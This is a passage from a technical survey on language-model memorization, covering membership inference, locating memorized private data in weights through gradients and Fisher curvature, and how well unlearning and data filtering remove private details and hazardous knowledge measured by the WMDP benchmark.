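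*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that the tests do work on language models if one combines the evidence from many documents. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.55 for one document would reach about 0.90 for collections of 100. Pooling could help a publisher who suspects that a company trained on its whole archive, but not someone whose phone number appears in one document. It also amplifies small differences in date or topic.

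### Finding the private words in a text

A score for a whole text can be misleading even when the membership test is correct. Suppose training lowers the loss only on the ten digits of a phone number in a 100-token letter, by 2 per digit. The average reduction over the letter is 0.2 per token, so a harmless text whose loss falls by 0.3 on every token would rank higher.

*Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) therefore scores each token separately. The score compares the model's probability for the actual token with the average probability from reference models, and adds a measure of how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with the private words marked. The scores for whole texts correlated only weakly with those for the private tokens, and in the highest-scoring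 texts the model had mainly memorized other words.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version that needs only one reference model. They split the records into two halves, train a model on each, and subtract one model's log-probability for a token from the other's. The difference is small if both halves support the prediction. If a phone number occurs in only one half, the model trained on that half gives it a higher probability.

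They applied this score and three others to private details in student essays, job applications and medical cases. Memorization kept growing long after the loss on held-out data stopped improving, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. Stopping training early prevented much of it, but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details. In another experiment, the model had to produce applicants' portal numbers. It memorized the numbers when the rule behind them was too hard to learn, but when the rule was simple, it learned the rule and memorized almost nothing about individual applicants.

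Both methods use probabilities, not gradients. But a text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so testers could break down gradient-based scores by token too. Either kind of token score shows what the model has memorized, not whether that content is private. Tao and Shokri assume that the auditor already knows which words are sensitive.

### Why membership and extraction can diverge

Detecting that a text was in the training data depends on how much training on it changed the model's predictions, while extracting the text depends on how likely the model is to produce it now. Suppose training doubles the probability of each digit of a ten-digit phone number from 0.1 to 0.2. The whole number becomes about a thousand times more likely, which is strong evidence that it was in the training data. But the model would still produce it only about once in ten million attempts. This may be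 why Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how confidently their attack identified a text and how easy the text was to extract.

Conversely, a model may reveal content even when a membership test finds nothing, as with a single copy of a common licence or with private details. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data can overlap substantially with it, and that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. For example, the training data may not include a patient's letter but may include another document with the same phone number. A membership test on the letter could then correctly come back negative while the model still reveals the number.

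## Can sensitivity show where in the weights memorized content lies?

An extraction attack can show that a model has stored a phone number, but not which weights store it. If developers knew which weights did, they could change only those. Parameter sensitivity measures seem well suited to finding them, because a per-example gradient has one entry for every weight.

However, "where" can mean several things. Weights are influential if changing them changes the model's prediction of the number. They are specific if changing them affects little else. A set of weights is complete if nobody could recover the number from the other weights. In the two-weight model, w₂ meets all three conditions for the odd example with the label 5. The prediction for that example depends on w₂, no other prediction does, and setting w₂ to 0 gives the same model as retraining without the example. In large models,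 researchers have often found influential weights. They have had less success finding specific ones, and there is hardly any evidence that they have found complete sets.

### Sharp for one text, flat for the dataset

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. Moving the weights in one direction affects every example slightly, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average curvature is 1. Moving the weights in another direction affects only one memorized text, with a curvature of 50, so the average is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The direction with the highest curvature for the memorized text therefore has one of the lowest average curvatures over the dataset.

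The two-weight model shows how one could use this. Its average Fisher matrix has an entry of 0.99 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂. Someone who didn't know about the odd example could still erase its memorized label by setting w₂, the weight with the lower average curvature, to zero. This would leave every ordinary prediction unchanged.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It describes memorized examples as individually sharp, but some of the work it cites for this, by Garg and colleagues and Ravikumar and colleagues, measured the loss's curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. The reversal doesn't depend on that claim, because both kinds of example in the two-weight model have the same Fisher trace. The odd example's direction is flat on average only because no other example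 uses it.

Repetition should therefore weaken the effect. If 50 of the 1,000 examples were copies of the memorized text, the average curvature in its direction would be 2.5, higher than in the shared direction.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* provides some evidence that rare memorized texts lie in directions in the weights that training on other data barely affects. The researchers compared the gradient direction of each of 128 sequences with the weight updates that other training data would cause. In Pythia-1B, the gradients of memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data were, on average, nearly perpendicular to those updates for most of training, so training on other data hardly disturbed these sequences. Memorized sequences that occurred more often had gradients that conflicted with the updates, which may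 be why memorizing them took repeated exposure. The researchers simulated the updates from saved checkpoints, so these results are estimates of what happened in the original training run.

### Cutting out the flat directions

A weight matrix with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a model with 7 billion parameters, contains about 45 million weights. Its part of the Fisher matrix would have about 2 quadrillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two much smaller matrices. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix W is again an outer product, gaᵀ, of the error signal g at W's output and the activations a that enter W. If a and g vary independently, then

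F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of G by the whole of A. Together, G and A have only about 138 million entries.

Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens of training text. They drew labels from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher matrix requires. They then computed the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. An eigenvector uᵢ of G and an eigenvector vⱼ of A together give a component uᵢvⱼᵀ with the same shape as W. The component's average curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, and Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the amount of that component in W.

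The edit sorts the components by curvature, keeps the sharpest ones until they make up 60% of the total, and sets the others to zero:

W_edited = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the components it keeps

For example, if G and A each had eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 81, 9, 9 and 1, and the edit would keep only the component with curvature 81.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. Feed-forward blocks process each token's representation separately, while attention blocks move information between tokens. They tested the edit on 500 passages of training text that the original model could recite, and on 512 historical quotations that it could complete from memory but that they had not used to design the edit.

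They compared it with BalancedSubnet, a supervised mask from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. The mask switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. They also tried a simpler edit that ignores curvature and removes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices.

| Edit of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
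|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Supervised mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The K-FAC edit worked much better than the mask on passages that neither had targeted. Also, when prompted with a memorized passage, the masked model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, so an attacker would know the passage had been targeted.

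But the singular-value edit did about as well as the K-FAC edit on this model, so the result is weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies the weights used for recitation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may line up with high-curvature directions, but they didn't test this directly. Curvature made more difference in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

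Counting only exact recitations also understates how much memorized text remained after the K-FAC edit. The 7-billion-parameter model still got 23.8% of the quotations at least three-quarters right. Changing the position of the prompts increased the average length of exactly recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

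### What else uses the flat directions

The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a relevant article. In a separate test, the edit generally damaged recall of rare facts most. Performance on some logic tasks improved slightly. The supervised mask did much less damage to arithmetic and remembered facts, with accuracy of 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA.

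One would expect these side effects if low average curvature means that few texts use a direction, whatever they use it for. In the two-weight model, the edit would erase the odd label just as thoroughly if 5 were a correct and useful answer. The activations in OLMo-2 are consistent with this. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. So ordinary text also uses the flat directions, though somewhat less.

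Computing G and A requires no list of memorized passages, but Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit. They tried various thresholds and combinations of up to three layers, and checked how much each reduced recitation. A developer who didn't know of any memorized passages would have to guess which layers to edit.

The K-FAC edit removes directions that memorized texts, as a group, tend to use. Its main limitation for someone worried about a particular phone number is that the calculation doesn't take that number into account. It doesn't show which of these directions the number uses, and the number could survive the edit.

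### An exact Fisher matrix in a small network

K-FAC is an approximation, so its errors might explain the mixed results. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the exact Fisher matrix of each layer in ResNet-20, a small image network. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. Since nothing about a noise image predicts its label, the network could fit these images only by memorizing them. It reached 100% accuracy on all its training data.

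The researchers then restricted one layer's weights to its sharpest Fisher directions and gradually increased the number of directions. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both training and test photographs, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their training labels. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together, so no number of directions separated them. The method can therefore fail in some layers even with an exact Fisher matrix.

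In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. The result depended on which data they used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a late convolutional layer, a matrix computed only from correctly labelled photographs separated the memorized labels from the real task, and the network partly recovered the true labels. A matrix computed from all the training data separated them less well. When the researchers combined the layers, the separation largely disappeared unless they computed the matrix only from correctly labelled photographs.

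This is a problem for an auditor, who would need to know which data are free of memorized content before looking for it. It may be less serious for a language model trained on a huge corpus, because a small random sample would contain few memorized passages.

They also tested a tiny transformer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. When the training data had too few different problems, the model memorized them and got worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from one feed-forward block recovered about half of the lost performance. Making the same edit in every other part of the model hurt performance, so here too one has to know where to apply it.

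Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to explain why flat directions contain useful information as well as noise. The model has r useful features and d useless ones with a variance of 1, and it fits n examples with partly wrong labels. A useful feature stands out from the useless ones only if its variance is above

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 250 useless features and 1,000 more examples than useful features, the variance threshold is 1.5. Features with a lower variance mix with the noise, so removing the flat directions also removes part of those features. This could be one reason language models lose rare facts, although no one has shown that the linear model describes those losses.

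### Removing the directions of a single image

The experiments so far averaged the Fisher matrix over many examples. To target one example, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for that example alone and removed that matrix's sharpest directions from the weights.

With ten classes, a single image has at most nine such directions. The gradients of the ten log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities, add up to zero, so any nine determine the tenth. Removing nine directions therefore removes every direction that can be identified from the per-example Fisher matrix.

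The researchers targeted one noise image by removing nine directions taken from it, but accuracy on all 500 noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, a loss of about 120 images. Accuracy on photographs barely changed, staying at 100.0% on a sample of training photographs and falling from 84.3% to 83.4% on the test set. The directions were therefore specific to noise images as a group, but not to the chosen image.

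The results differed for wrongly labelled photographs. Removing nine directions taken from one of them left the network's memorized answers intact for 99.8% of all the wrongly labelled photographs. For the targeted photographs, the network returned to the true label more often than it kept the false one. The difference from noise images may arise because the network represents those images similarly and memorizes them using shared features, whereas the photographs differ more from each other.

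Bernstein and colleagues write that this type of editing "does not support fine-grained deletion" of the kind unlearning requires. They also point out that the Fisher matrix covers only very small changes in the weights, while setting a whole direction to zero can be a large change. The K-FAC edit has the same theoretical gap.

Removing a single example would be harder for text. A ten-token secret in a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary could have nearly 500,000 Fisher directions instead of nine. Most would probably have negligible curvature, but someone would have to choose a cutoff. Many would also be shared with other text, since the model uses much of the same computation to write any ten-digit number.

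### Do localization methods find the right neurons?

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tests five methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorized text. A neuron here is one of the values that a feed-forward block computes, together with the weights that carry it to the output. Integrated gradients, the method closest to parameter sensitivity, adds up how strongly the prediction of the text responds to a neuron as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Another method, Hard Concrete, trains a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the text.

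For passages that models had memorized during pretraining, Chang and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest. They then measured how much the share of correctly predicted tokens fell, both in the target passage and in other memorized passages. The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B in percentage points.

| Method | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
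|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (a similar trained mask) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All of the methods found influential neurons, since switching off random ones changed almost nothing. Integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages, but it erased much less of the target than the trained masks. Even with Hard Concrete, the model predicted roughly two in five of the target's tokens correctly, so the method hadn't found everything the model uses to recite the passage.

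In GPT-2, switching off the neurons for one postal address often damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues note that the method may be imprecise, or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, no method could separate the passages fully. This matters for privacy because the content that a developer wants to keep may be very similar to the content they want to delete.

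*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that collateral damage depends partly on the model itself. With the data and unlearning algorithms held fixed, models with more separate internal representations consistently lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Locating memorized content more precisely might therefore not be enough if the model stores a private number in the same place as public ones.

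To check the methods against a known answer, Chang and colleagues also planted new sentences in randomly chosen neurons. They fine-tuned only the outgoing weights of these neurons until the model had memorized one sentence, keeping all other weights fixed. When they planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and had each method select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of four models. This is good recall, but at least four-fifths of the selected neurons were wrong, because the method selected five times as many neurons as had been planted. The model also may not have needed every planted neuron to reproduce the sentence.

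These tests also leave out much of the model. Chang and colleagues searched only the feed-forward blocks, while *Guess or Recall?* (2025) looks for memorization only in attention. Neither search could establish that a set of weights includes all those that store the memorized content.

### Why a successful edit doesn't reveal the location

A common way to check a sensitivity map is to edit the weights it highlights and see whether the memorized text disappears. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model could recite the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. Memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall than other paragraphs, but a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers.

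They then computed the gradient of an objective that makes a memorized paragraph less likely while leaving predictions for other text unchanged. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients erased memorized paragraphs at least as well as changing all the weights, and did less damage to other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work.

This shows that the selected weights are influential, but it is weaker evidence that they store the paragraphs, because Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights that most affect the objective and then optimized the same objective. One attention component in layer 1 stood out and focused on rare words. Changing a single distinctive word in the prompt, such as "email", could also make up to 45 of the 50 recited tokens wrong. So the component may help the model recognize the start of a memorized paragraph, while other weights hold the continuation.

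*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* also found lower layers to be the most involved, and the researchers could disrupt memorization in the finished model by changing a small set of weights that had been influential early in training. The length of the gradient followed broadly similar trends in memorized and other sequences. The two differed more clearly in how closely a sequence's gradient aligned with the update that training on the sequence would produce. This alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for sequences that the model hadn't memorized. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results for language models in layers 23 to 25 of 32, so different measures and edits evidently favour different parts of a model.

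Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a more general reason for caution. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject, so that the model can no longer complete the fact. It then restores the original internal values in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In one example, noise reduced the probability the model gave "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.92 to 0.001. Layers that restore much of the lost probability presumably carry the fact.

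Hase and colleagues then edited the model at different layers to replace each fact with a false one. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better in layers where it gives high values. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They got similar results when they tried to erase facts. Across all the variants they tried, adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

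Their explanation is that each layer adds information to a running representation, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. If so, a model might stop giving a phone number after an edit even though the weights that hold it haven't changed. The edit would only have suppressed the number, and its apparent success would be misleading evidence about where the number is stored.

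The result from Hase and colleagues doesn't directly refute sensitivity-based maps, because causal tracing changes internal activations instead of measuring gradients or curvature, and because they tested only short facts. Other work suggests that the problem is wider. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which an edit seems to confirm a location that is clearly wrong. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined methods that restrict unlearning to selected weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their work as finding no causal relation between targeting those weights and successful unlearning. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a fact is stored in a few neurons.

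Developers of privacy tools nevertheless rely on sensitivity to locate memorized content. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes DEPN, which uses gradients to find and edit "privacy neurons", and WAGLE, which scores each weight by its importance for unlearning while trying to preserve the model's usefulness. Stopping a leak with one of these tools is useful, but it doesn't confirm that the content was stored where the tool located it.

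### Planting private records in chosen weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where in the weights a memorized record is stored. Comparing a gradient map with another localization method only shows whether the two agree, and both could be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues therefore chose where to put private records before training on them.

They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal details, including phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the available weights. Text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so an ideal method would change only the weights assigned to the forget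 groups.

This test is more realistic than planting one sentence while the rest of the model is frozen, because the models kept learning ordinary language at the same time. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original models' scores.

Boglioni and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods often stopped the models from revealing the details, but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks much better. So the difficulty was in finding the right weights, since gradients could erase a record once those weights were known.

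The experiment used random masks to force the forget set and the retain set into different weights, so it doesn't show that records are as easy to separate after ordinary training. The address experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that real models may store similar records together. Each group also contained 200 people, so a method could locate a group without locating one person's phone number. It could then pass this test without being able to delete that number and keep the other 199 people's details.

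## Do these measures find hazardous knowledge that many documents teach?

Measures that score one example at a time may miss hazardous knowledge that a thousand documents teach. The argument has three steps:

- These measures respond to what is distinctive about an example.
- When many documents teach the same thing, what they teach is not distinctive of any one of them.
- So every document can have a low score even if the model has learned the material completely.

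The argument is mostly right, but it doesn't cover everything an auditor might look for, and it doesn't apply to methods that score a whole body of text together.

### Why low scores can add up to full knowledge

Counterfactual memorization, gradient uniqueness (GNQ) and the original form of Fisher information loss (FIL) all compare an example with the rest of the data, so their scores depend on how distinctive the example is. The gradient norm doesn't make that comparison, but it can also miss knowledge that many documents teach, because it is small for any text the model predicts well.

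It is less certain that documents teaching common material will score low. Two papers may describe the same procedure in different words, and either could score high because of an unusual phrase or an author's name rather than the procedure itself. Papers on any subject can also have large gradients early in training, when the model predicts almost everything badly.

The two-weight model shows how individual scores can miss what a group teaches. Suppose all 100 ordinary examples have the label 1. The fitted value of w₁ is then 1, and leaving out any one example doesn't change it, so each example has a counterfactual effect of zero. But leaving out all 100 would keep w₁ at 0 and raise the loss on each from 0 to 0.5. The individual effects sum to zero, so an auditor can't recover the group's effect from them.

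GNQ behaves similarly. At zero weights, with λ = 1, each of these examples scores 0.01. If we treat all 100 as one record and add up their gradients, that record scores 10,000. So we can score a group, but someone has to decide which documents belong to it. A high group score also doesn't show that the content is dangerous, since a hundred recipes for the same soup would score high too.

Abdelghafar and colleagues designed GNQ to give common knowledge low scores. This is appropriate for privacy, because a model's ability to complete a sentence about Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo doesn't show whether the sentence was in its training data. But the low score is misleading when the concern is dangerous knowledge.

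The fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of how much a GNQ ranking misses. In two random draws of 20 sentences, the model recited three of the well-known facts. If about half of the sentences drawn were facts, the model could recite roughly 15% of them, or 30 of the 200 in the experiment. The 80 sentences with the highest GNQ included only six facts that it could recite. So perhaps four-fifths of the facts it could recite were outside the top fifth of the ranking, although an estimate based on three sentences could easily be wrong. The result is also only weak evidence about knowledge that many documents teach during the same training run, because GPT-2 had already learned most of these facts before fine-tuning.

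### A detail from a single source

The argument does not apply to a technical detail that appears in only one paper. As with the odd example in the two-weight model, nothing else teaches the detail, so leaving the paper out would remove it. Per-example measures should do better on such details, for the same reason they should do better on phone numbers.

An auditor would still need to score tokens separately, since the detail may be one number in a long paper. The model may also not have learned the detail from a single mention. A high score would put the paper in a long list with misprints, private letters and strange jokes, so someone would have to select the documents on dangerous subjects first and use the scores only to rank those.

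The false sentences that Abdelghafar and colleagues used are a poor substitute for rare technical details. A claim that spaghetti grows in underwater caves tends to produce a long gradient because it contradicts what the model has learned. A true but obscure measurement may be one of several values to which the model already assigns reasonable probability, in which case its gradient would be shorter.

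A model may also have to assemble a procedure from parts. Suppose each of five steps appears in a different paper and nowhere else. Leaving any one paper out of training would stop the model from completing the procedure. But per-example measures test the model on each paper's own text, not on the procedure, so they wouldn't show that the five papers together teach it.

### What happens to rare and common facts

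Results from the K-FAC edit, which removes the directions in a model's weights where the loss has the lowest average curvature, are some indirect evidence that models store rare and common facts differently. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on one of the rarest, which links companies to their chief executives, fell by 78% relative to the original model. Accuracy on common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, changed by at most a few percentage points.

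Their ordering only approximates an ordering by frequency. They sorted the relations by how often an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, had formed a simple linear representation of them. The relations also differ in other ways, such as how often their answers change. Companies change their chief executives, so the training data may contain several conflicting answers, while a country's largest city rarely changes.

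If the pattern holds for hazardous knowledge, the edit would tend to remove obscure details and leave widely taught material intact. It would also remove obscure harmless facts.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge with exam questions

Studying knowledge instead of documents requires a test of what a model knows. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, though later papers use a version with 3,668. The questions leave out the most sensitive information but cover knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues expect a model that scores poorly to lack the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model that scores well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

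Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, the model doesn't see the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

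A low score is also weak evidence of removal if the developer has only suppressed the answers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports lowering a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by less than one percentage point. The method redirects the model's internal activations without changing any weights, so the weights still contained all the knowledge.

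### Scoring a whole body of text

A developer can avoid the argument about distributed knowledge by computing sensitivity for a set of documents together. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) introduced an early method of this kind. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains, it compares each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retain set, and shrinks the weight towards zero if

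Fᵢ(forget set) / Fᵢ(retain set) ≥ t

Fᵢ is the entry for weight i on the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, averaged over the set, and t is a threshold the developer chooses.

In the two-weight model with all ordinary labels set to 1, the forget set could be the 100 ordinary examples and the retain set the odd one. The true Fisher matrix's entry for w₁ is then 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set, so the method would shrink w₁, which is the right weight, even though none of the 100 examples matters individually. The empirical Fisher matrix would be zero here, but that is less of a problem for text from a large corpus, where the gradient usually isn't zero.

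A more serious problem is that harmless knowledge may use the same weights. If 50 of the ordinary examples were hazardous and 50 were harmless, the ratio for w₁ would be 1. No threshold could then erase the hazardous half and keep the harmless half.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, tested this method on the WMDP biology questions with Gemma-2-2B. They used only the 522 questions that the model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer options. For each unlearning method, they looked for the settings that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on a set of MMLU questions.

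| Method | WMDP biology questions still answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Selective synaptic dampening | 99.4% |
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on hazardous text) | 99.4% |
| RMU (disrupts the model's internal representation of hazardous text) | 50.0% |
| Dynamic guardrail (the method Muhamed and colleagues propose) | 29.6% |

Selective synaptic dampening removed the answers to only three of the 522 questions. It might have removed more if the researchers had allowed more damage to the model, but the result suggests that these Fisher ratios don't separate hazardous biology well from everything else the model learned.

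The dynamic guardrail also uses Fisher information, but computes it for a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This Fisher information describes how the autoencoder's weights affect its reconstruction of that state, not how the language model's weights affect its predictions. Under the paper's assumptions, a feature's Fisher information is proportional to its average squared activation, so selecting features by Fisher information means choosing those that are much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. When enough tokens in a prompt activate the chosen features, the guardrail sets those features to a large negative value.

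The guardrail suppresses hazardous answers without changing the language model's weights. Its success shows that hazardous questions activate recognizable features, but not that Fisher information identifies the weights that store the answers.

The 99% limit is also a poor check on damage to related knowledge, because Muhamed and colleagues left out the subject most likely to be damaged in each test. For the biology test, the MMLU questions covered history, computer science, geography and human ageing, but none came from the exam's biology subjects. For the cybersecurity test, biology replaced computer science.

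*RepSelect* (2026) compares unlearning methods using ordinary web text from the same field as the hazardous facts. On biology, only the paper's own method achieved meaningful unlearning while keeping the damage to performance on that text within a fixed limit. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also tests related knowledge, using MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and finds a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping other knowledge. It concludes that a low WMDP score alone doesn't show selective forgetting.

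Newer methods use sensitivity to guide unlearning instead of relying on it alone. In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), unlearning with weights selected by WAGLE reduced accuracy from 45% to 27.4% on the cybersecurity questions and from 58.5% to 56.2% on MMLU. The activation method achieved similar results without changing any weights, so the scores can't show whether WAGLE found where the knowledge was stored.

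*FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case where several organizations hold the hazardous and harmless data and can't share them. Each organization trains its own changes to the model, and a central server combines them. The empirical Fisher matrix determines how much weight each change gets for each parameter. With accuracy on the biology questions reduced to about 43%, the combined model scored 48.3% on MMLU, compared with 45.9% for an earlier way of combining the changes. The earlier method also scales the changes differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Fisher information.

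Shah and colleagues trained the model to forget using all 1,273 WMDP biology questions and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. A model could do worse on those questions without losing the underlying knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a better design, which uses separate sets of questions to locate the knowledge, remove it and test the result.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

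All of these methods start with a forget set. An auditor could instead start with a question that the model answers correctly and ask which training documents taught it the answer. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a question q would rise if document z had been left out of training:

influence of z on q ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_q and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the question and on the document, and H is the same matrix as in the formula for FIL. H⁻¹g_z is the shift in the fitted weights, and multiplying it by g_q converts it into a change in the loss on the question. This approach is more promising for hazardous knowledge than scoring documents on their own text, because the auditor chooses what knowledge to ask about. A document can rank highly even if it shares few words with the question.

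When many documents teach an answer, each has only a small influence on it. If 1,000 documents contribute equally, the ten highest-ranked account for only 1% of the total influence. Small errors in the estimates could then determine which documents rank highest.

Influence-function estimates are easy to add up over a group, but the sum can be badly wrong. In the original two-weight model, half the ordinary labels are 0 and half are 2. For a question with input (1, 0) and answer 2, each of the 50 examples labelled 2 has an estimated influence of 0.01, for a total of 0.5. Actually leaving out all 50 would move w₁ from 1 to 0 and raise the loss from 0.5 to 2, which is three times the estimated increase. If all 100 labels are 1 instead, every gradient is zero at the fit, so the estimate for the whole group is zero even though the model learned the answer only from that group.

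The difficulties with H⁻¹ that affect FIL also apply in large language models. Liu and Yang's search for the sources of leaked private text often went wrong, even though they had specific strings to look for.

Even with a good list of relevant documents, unlearning may not be selective. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) studies requests to stop a model from reproducing a particular song or book when nobody knows which training documents contain parts of it. Forget sets built by searching for relevant text didn't lead to selective suppression. When the researchers chose documents using knowledge of how they would test the model, unlearning stopped nearly all of the unwanted continuations but also suppressed many passages that nobody had asked to remove. Hazardous knowledge is probably a harder case, since it has no original text to compare documents with.

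### Removing the documents before training

The most direct way to find out what a set of documents teaches a model is to train one without them. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant papers. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

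O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered model without showing it the answer options together, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Its accuracy stayed low even after a long attempt to teach it the material again. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the model could use hazardous information when the prompt contained it.

This experiment effectively measures counterfactual memorization for a whole subject, using accuracy on exam questions as the outcome. It shows that the removed documents together taught the model most of what the benchmark tests. It doesn't show how much any one document contributed, so it only partly supports the argument about distributed knowledge.

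The filter worked without any measure of sensitivity because it screened documents by their content. It was also imprecise. When the researchers tried adding a classifier to check the flagged documents for the last phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of them. Hazardous and harmless biology were also hard to separate in the evaluation. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP.

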